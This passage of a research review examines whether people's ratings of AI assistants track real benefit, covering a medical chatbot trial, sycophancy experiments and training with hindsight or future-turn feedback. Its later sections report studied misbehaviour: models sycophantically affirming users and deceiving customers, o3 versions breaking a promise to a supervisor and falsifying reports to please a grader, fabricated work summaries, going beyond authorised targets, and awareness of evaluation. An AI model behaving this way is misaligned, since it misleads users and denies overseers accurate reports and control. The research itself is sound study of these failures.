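*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether assistants help the public with health decisions, a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors. They chose among five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

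The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without any human user. The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The chatbot groups chose the right action about as often as the control group, but they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups. People who had searched the web instead of using a chatbot were also more likely to think of the serious conditions that doctors had flagged.

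The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop occurred largely because users didn't give the models all the information they needed. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told the one who mentioned that the headache came on suddenly to seek emergency care, and told the other, who didn't mention this, to lie down in a dark room.

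A doctor would have asked about that. Bean and colleagues point out that patients don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors interview them, and that assistants will need similar skills. The questions that Shaikh and colleagues found missing from models' replies would have helped here.

The second drop happened after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people were barely better than chance at telling relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. When asked to justify a choice, one participant said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

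Using GPT-4o did not improve people's decisions, but it made them more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to family and friends for medical purposes. People who used the other two models were no more likely than the control group to say this.

Approval may still have ranked the chatbots sensibly against each other. GPT-4o's users named between 0.42 and 0.54 relevant conditions on average (95% confidence interval), compared with 0.34 to 0.43 for Command R+ and 0.55 to 0.67 for the control group. Annotators who only compare one model's reply with another's can identify the better chatbot, but their choices can't show whether a web search would have served the user better than either.

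The trial used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions or convey their advice more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but are unsure whether this will help real users. Participants also only imagined having the symptoms, so they didn't feel the fear of someone who is actually ill. The trial did not compare different tones or stages of training, so it provides no evidence that sympathetic language or feedback training caused the poor results.

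The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios. This is a reason to be cautious about any experiment that uses simulated users to predict human outcomes, including Williams and colleagues' work on training from user feedback.

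### Advice about other people

Personal advice is harder to score because a quarrel with a friend has no established right answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used other people's judgements as the standard. They first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, affirmed what a user had done or planned to do.

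The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time and the models 48 points more, or about 87%, which is more than twice as often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had ruled that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they affirmed the action in 47%. These three figures, 48, 51 and 47, average 48.7. A chart by the technology news site The Decoder also gives the models' leads over people on general advice in percentage points, from 38 to 55.

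Only the first of these three figures compares models with a human rate that wasn't fixed in advance. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because the researchers selected posts where the community had ruled against the poster, and the average seems to be calculated with a human rate of zero for harmful statements too.

The rates for general advice and harmful statements also leave out replies that took no side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to requests for advice explicitly affirmed or rejected the user's action. The 87% affirmation rate covers only those 885, so about a quarter of all replies explicitly affirmed the action. When the models did take a side, they still affirmed users far more often than people did.

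Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the readers who had condemned it. In the third, people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot affirmed users about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming version, in points on seven-point scales.

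| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

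People gave the affirming adviser better ratings on every measure, and came away surer of themselves and less willing to apologise or make changes. Most of these outcomes are self-reports, and willingness is only an intention. But participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% of those who had talked to the disapproving adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the affirming one.

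The first experiment also separated warmth from agreement. Half of the replies had a friendly, human-like tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, whereas the verdict had a large effect on both. If this holds more widely, an assistant can sound kind without distorting a user's judgement, as long as it doesn't endorse behaviour it shouldn't.

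In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less and rated its replies lower, but its verdict influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't necessarily mean that someone has discounted the advice.

The experiments had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often read neutral replies as approval. Without that baseline, nobody can say how much of the difference came from affirmation and how much from criticism. This matters most for the real conflicts. In the imagined ones, a crowd had judged the person to be in the wrong, so a stronger sense of being right was arguably a mistake. The real ones had no such verdict, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, so the disapproving chatbot could have misled them.

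Another set of experiments, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, did include a more neutral comparison. Some participants discussed political issues such as gun control with a sycophantic or disagreeable chatbot, while others chatted about owning cats and dogs. As the article's title indicates, flattery affected how people saw both the topic and themselves.

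### Where ratings and results agree

The table below sets people's ratings beside their results in the six main studies.

| Study | What people rated | What researchers measured | Did the two agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayer and colleagues | Which game partner they preferred | Team score | Poorly, though Omit did well on both |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Helpfulness; suggestions accepted | Time per coding task | Partly: GPT-3.5 led on both, but CodeLlama-34b saved time and came last in the ratings |
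| Sabouri and colleagues | Ranking of eight styles of advice | Gain in accuracy | Poorly: the favourite brought no significant gain |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Chance that an answer was right | Whether it was right | Readers were overconfident |
| Bean and colleagues | Whether they would recommend chatbots for medical use | Conditions named; course of action chosen | No: GPT-4o's users were keener than the control group but did no better |
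| Cheng and colleagues | Quality, trust, likelihood of returning | Feeling in the right; willingness to repair; apologies | No, if the user was at fault |

A mismatch between ratings and results doesn't always mean an assistant has misled someone. The game displayed both players' scores, and the fact-checkers learned after each claim whether they had been right. Both groups could see how they were doing and still preferred a considerate partner or a quick, uncomplicated adviser. People may reasonably want those things, just as a programmer may reasonably dislike waiting 10 seconds for a reply.

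The case for the fourth claim is stronger where people formed a false belief. Readers overestimated the chance that a model's answer was right. Some people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model described the model as "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. Those who saw the model as more objective were also more affected by its flattery.

Ratings can also be informative. Among the chat assistants for programmers, people rated GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 highest, and the GPT models did save time. In the fact-checking study, one style raised doubts by asking confusing questions. The fact-checkers rated it near the bottom, and it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. In the medical trial, people were more confident in their choice of action when it was right.

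Approval was also more informative when Mozannar and colleagues measured it a little later. They checked whether accepted code was still in the program after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. By this measure, the larger CodeLlama model did better than the smaller one, which is consistent with it saving programmers more time. Programmers accept a suggestion on a first impression, and leaving the code in place suggests that it still looked useful after a closer look.

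### When feeling understood is the benefit

Some people talk to an assistant to feel better, and a good rating from them partly reflects whether they did. In six studies with 3,341 participants, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people were less afraid of being judged after receiving support from an AI than from a human. In the first three studies, this lower fear in turn improved their well-being, so it may help people seeking support that the listener is a machine.

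But feeling supported by an assistant may not improve someone's life for long. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (2025) reached the result in its title by comparing the effects of advice from a chatbot with those of general conversation with one. People's willingness to act on the advice was a poor sign that it would help them.

*Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, from UBC Psychology, reports a similar result for companionship in a randomised study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, the students either texted another student they had never met, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. A chatbot may therefore spare people the fear of being judged without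 making them less lonely.

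## What happens when the feedback is changed?

Researchers have tried to improve feedback by collecting ratings after people know how an assistant's advice turned out, and by scoring something other than the finished reply. These changes can also help test whether feedback causes the problem. Suppose developers train two copies of a model and vary only the feedback. If only one copy learns to look good at its users' expense, the feedback helped to cause the difference. The comparison should also include the model before training, because better feedback might improve a model that ordinary feedback had not harmed.

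### Rating advice after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison in a simulated shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, where the customer has to ask the assistant about the products. Under ordinary feedback, the customer compares two conversations as soon as they end. Under hindsight feedback, the customer compares them after deciding what to buy and learning whether the product has the feature. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer and simulated the outcome.

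The two kinds of feedback correspond to two averages:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

Here s is the state of the world, including what the products are really like; z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation; and U is how much the customer benefits. The state of mind appears in both averages because it affects what the customer buys. But the simulator isn't given the conversation, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by persuading the simulator.

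The benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the feature the customer wants. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible purchase scores 1. Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the assistant leaves the customer 90% sure that the cheapest one has it. The foresight value of buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, while the hindsight value is −1. If the assistant tells the truth and the customer buys nothing, both values are 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under ordinary feedback but lower under hindsight feedback.

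| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers' satisfaction (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers' benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People's rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People's benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In simulations with Llama-2-7B, customers' satisfaction rose throughout training on ordinary feedback while the benefit to them fell, so the feedback made the assistant worse. Hindsight feedback raised the benefit, although the simulated customers were less satisfied.

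The other rows come from 200 people who used versions of Llama-3-8B. They asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met their needs, and could return it. Before buyers learned this, people rated the two assistants almost equally, so a developer relying on those ratings would have had no reason to pick the one that served people better. These early ratings were significantly associated with how much people benefited for the assistant trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005), but not for the other one (p = 0.47).

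This is good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, because the starting model and training method were the same. It is less direct evidence about human raters, since a language model supplied the training feedback in both conditions. The conditions also differed in more than timing, because the judge giving hindsight feedback saw a simulated outcome. The simulation need not be very accurate, however. When Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes itself, the benefit was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the much larger simulator.

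A shopper learns quickly whether a television has 8K resolution, but many consequences take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees only N steps into the future, the error in comparing two assistants is at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later steps lose importance, and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for N = 0, about 1.1 for N = 20 and 0.05 for N = 50. The person with flu might take the extra paracetamol, sleep well, and give the reassuring reply a thumbs-up the next morning. Asking later helps only if the question comes late enough.

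### Rating the rest of the conversation

Models rarely ask questions, and one suspected reason is that a question looks worse than an answer to someone who doesn't see what follows. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a request for a Python function that splits a text file into words using a library called NLTK. Reply A supplies the function immediately, but the function also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user requested. Reply B asks which method the user prefers, how to handle errors, and whether NLTK is installed.

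| What the score covers | Which reply wins |
|---|---|
| How helpful the first reply looks to a model judge | A |
| Whether the first reply solves the task | Neither: A's code is wrong and B has none |
| Task success, length and interactivity of the first reply | B, slightly |
| The first reply and up to three further turns | B, by a wide margin |

After reply A, the simulated user corrects the assistant's assumptions, but the final function is still wrong. After reply B, which asks a question, the assistant has the information it needs, and its function passes every test. Reply B looks worse at first but is well ahead by the second and third turns of the simulated conversation.

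To train on this difference, Wu and colleagues score a reply m by the average result of the conversations that might follow:

score(m) = E[R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation)]

R = task success − min(λ · length, 1) + interactivity

Length is the number of tokens the user must read and write, and λ sets the penalty per token. One language model plays the user to supply the continuations, and another scores interactivity. Because of the interactivity score, some of the reward still depends on how collaborative the assistant appears. This probably explains part of reply B's slight lead in the third row, before the question had produced anything useful.

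Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, offer a cleaner test of future turns. They use short factual questions that can mean different things to different people, such as one about "football". Each simulated user wants a particular answer, replies to the model's clarifying question, and then receives an answer. The clarifying question is scored by the share of users who get the answer they wanted. If three users have three different sports in mind, a direct answer can satisfy only one, while a good question might satisfy all three. When the two score equally, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

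In their main comparison, the researchers trained models on the same pairs of clarifying questions and varied only the labels. One set came from a public reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and the other came from later turns in the conversation. The table gives F1 scores, which measure on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the final answers matched those the users wanted.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
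|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Future-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Single-turn labels taught the models little about which questions were useful, but did them no real harm. Ordinary feedback seems to have lacked information here, whereas in the simulated shop it misled the assistant. Future-turn labels also have a second advantage in this comparison, because they depend on knowing each user's correct answer, which the public reward model did not have. Some of the gain may come from knowing the answers rather than from looking ahead.

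All the models in the table ask a question every time. Learning when to ask proved harder. When Zhang and colleagues let a version of Llama 2 choose between asking and answering, its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, barely above the 52.1% expected from random choices. It was somewhat better at recognising when it could safely answer directly (61.9%, against 55.4% for random choices).

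CollabLLM had a similar difficulty on a set of questions about short passages. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original Llama model, but it also asked on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If failing to ask for needed clarification is as bad as asking for it needlessly, CollabLLM is the better choice only when more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous. For questions about medicines, a wrong guess does much more harm than a needless request for clarification, so asking more often would make sense.

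In the same study, 201 people wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns. CollabLLM's users were the most satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than users of the original model. People using a version that the researchers had merely instructed to ask questions took longer than either group, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over." Ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth turns, while CollabLLM's rose, so here later ratings favoured asking questions more than earlier ones did. But the participants judged their own documents, and nobody else checked whether the documents were better.

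### Scoring empathy in two parts

It is harder for a judge to check whether a model has understood someone's feelings than to check a clarifying question, which the user can answer. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reward understanding feelings separately from expressing that understanding. Their model receives a message with a short description of the person and the situation. It first writes an analysis of what the person feels and needs, and then a reply. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scores the analysis for whether it identifies the emotion, its cause and any unspoken need. It scores the reply for expression, for how the person would probably receive it, and for general quality, including accuracy.

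The reward has essentially the same form as in Shi and colleagues' later empathy experiment, so an excellent reply can't make up for a bad analysis.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 examples and tested it on EQ-Bench3, in which a language model grades responses to difficult social situations. They then repeated the training, leaving out a different score each time.

| Training reward | Depth of insight (out of 20) | Warmth (out of 20) | Overall (out of 100) |
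|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 12.0 | 10.4 | 60.1 |
| All four scores | 13.8 | 12.7 | 66.6 |
| Without analysis | 12.4 | 11.8 | 62.3 |
| Without expression | 13.7 | 12.1 | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 13.4 | 11.7 | 65.6 |
| Without general quality | 13.4 | 13.1 | 64.9 |

Leaving out the analysis score removed about two thirds of the overall gain, while leaving out the expression score made little difference. Without the score for general quality, the model became warmer but less insightful, and worse at balancing emotional support with practical help. Wang and colleagues report that it drifted towards fawning replies that didn't solve the problem. This is what we would expect if rewarding displays of understanding encourages them at the expense of substance, although several of these differences are small.

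To some extent, a model can also earn the analysis score by only seeming to understand, because the judge reads only text and has no information about what the person actually felt. The instructions give the lowest mark to an analysis that contradicts the facts, but an accurate analysis that keeps to what the person said gets only three points out of five. For full marks, it must explain why the event matters to the person's "core identity, values, or existential needs". A person who is cautious about interpreting others might not infer that much from one message.

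In one of the paper's examples, Emily, a 32-year-old mother at home, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The original model replies that this is wonderful, while the trained model replies that the moment is "a little bittersweet" and that she deserves it. Wang and colleagues think the second reply shows deeper understanding, because a rare quiet moment implies tiredness. That may well be right, but Emily hasn't mentioned being tired and no one can ask her, so a model could do well just by treating every parent as exhausted.

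A reply can earn the other scores even more easily by only seeming to understand. To get top marks for expression, it needs "Linguistic Artistry", and to get top marks for reception, it must be likely to leave the person moved and eager to continue talking. But the person with flu may be best served by a reply that sends them to a pharmacist and ends the conversation.

Human judges gave the method some support. Sixty-eight people compared replies from PERM with replies from a model trained with a general reward model. On EQ-Bench3, they found PERM's more empathetic 66.7% of the time. On ordinary emotional messages, the split was exactly even. These judges also read about invented people. A stricter test would withhold part of a real person's account and check the model's analysis against it, much as researchers do when they measure empathic accuracy in couples.

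### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics, developers can avoid judges' impressions by giving a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A program compares the answer with a key, and for code it runs tests. The formula for the ideal trained model explains why this builds competence. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are correct and 20% contain a display of understanding, with no connection between the two. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the weight of correct answers by e² ≈ 7.39, so their share becomes

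(0.2 × 7.39) / (0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8) ≈ 65%.

The share of answers with a display stays at 20%, because a correct answer earns the same reward with or without one. Under the earlier reward for approval, that share rose from 20% to 65%. Displays that help the model reach the right answer, such as working through the steps carefully, would still become more common, and users would have good reason to welcome them.

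The model must get some answers right to begin with, or training has nothing to reinforce. The check must also cover what matters. After training, Wen and colleagues' programming model passed its two easy tests more often but did not produce more correct programs.

A program can check only part of the advice an assistant gives. It could verify that a flu drink contains paracetamol and add up the tablets, but it could not tell whether the assistant had picked out the fact this person needed, or whether a frightened reader would take in the warning. As Wang and colleagues point out, emotional intelligence has no definite correct answers, so developers turn to people's preferences or to language models that simulate users.

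A developer could combine the two approaches by rewarding checkable facts automatically and leaving the rest to judges. The GPT-4o update suggests that the balance between them would matter. The model's ability to vary its tone with the task would matter too.

### Pleasing an automatic grader

A model can still tailor its answers to its grader when that grader is a program instead of a person. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied whether reinforcement learning makes a model do what it believes its grader will reward. The study used four intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

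Behaviour alone can't settle the question, because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader act alike when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that set them apart. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The score is

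Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the copy with that belief uses style f, and logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive score means that the model sides with the grader. Teaching only the grader's preference would not have been enough, since a helpful model might infer that users want the same thing.

Across 14 coding tests, the score rose from early to late training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict. It changed much less when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to any authority it read about. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

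The same method worked for honesty. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, and then finds that it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Belief about the grader | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

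On the logit scale, the difference between the two beliefs grew from about 0.75 to 4.2. In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership and the grader wanted opposite things, so the late version usually acted against the leadership's wishes. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The late version's behavior changed with its beliefs about the grader. A mere habit of pleasing would not have changed in this way, so the model had something closer to a motive, at least in the sense that it adjusted to a particular audience. Højmark and colleagues don't claim to know whether pleasing the grader was the model's final aim or a means to something else.

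Their study shows that the incentive to please can persist without a human rater. It doesn't show that automatic grading is worse, because it didn't include a version of o3 trained on human approval for comparison. The models also hadn't received the safety training that a released product receives, and the invented beliefs may have affected them in unintended ways. Siding with a grader does no harm when the grader rewards the right thing. A model has little room to please a grader without doing the task well if the grader checks mathematics against a correct answer key, but a lot if it judges empathetic prose.

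### What laboratories measure now

AI companies publish system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks, and several from 2026 include tests of honesty or sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinates less, but gives "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, slightly more often. Counting these replies as well is sensible, since a model could lower its sycophancy score just by disagreeing more.

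*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 80.0% for honesty on questions with false premises, up from 76.0% for the best earlier model. The question about the flu drink also rests on a false premise, that a different product must contain a different medicine. The improvement was larger on requests with missing context, from 80.8% to 93.8%. On the MASK honesty test, Mythos Preview matched the earlier best of 95.4%.

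The largest reported gains are in how honestly models describe their own work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra fabricated completed work much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains matter because a user who receives a finished program often can't see what the model did to produce it.

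Companies sometimes use "understanding" in a narrower sense than users might expect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes substantial improvements in understanding user intent. OpenAI tested this partly by measuring whether the model went beyond its authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Respecting a limit is part of doing what a user wants, but this test doesn't measure whether the model would notice that someone had misunderstood their medicine.

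Comparisons between releases also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because a new model may differ from the last in size, data and every stage of training. These honesty and sycophancy scores don't measure how often people accept the remaining errors.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks when the model reasons in writing about how it will be graded, and warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Written reasoning doesn't reveal every case. Højmark and colleagues recount that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned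 grading.
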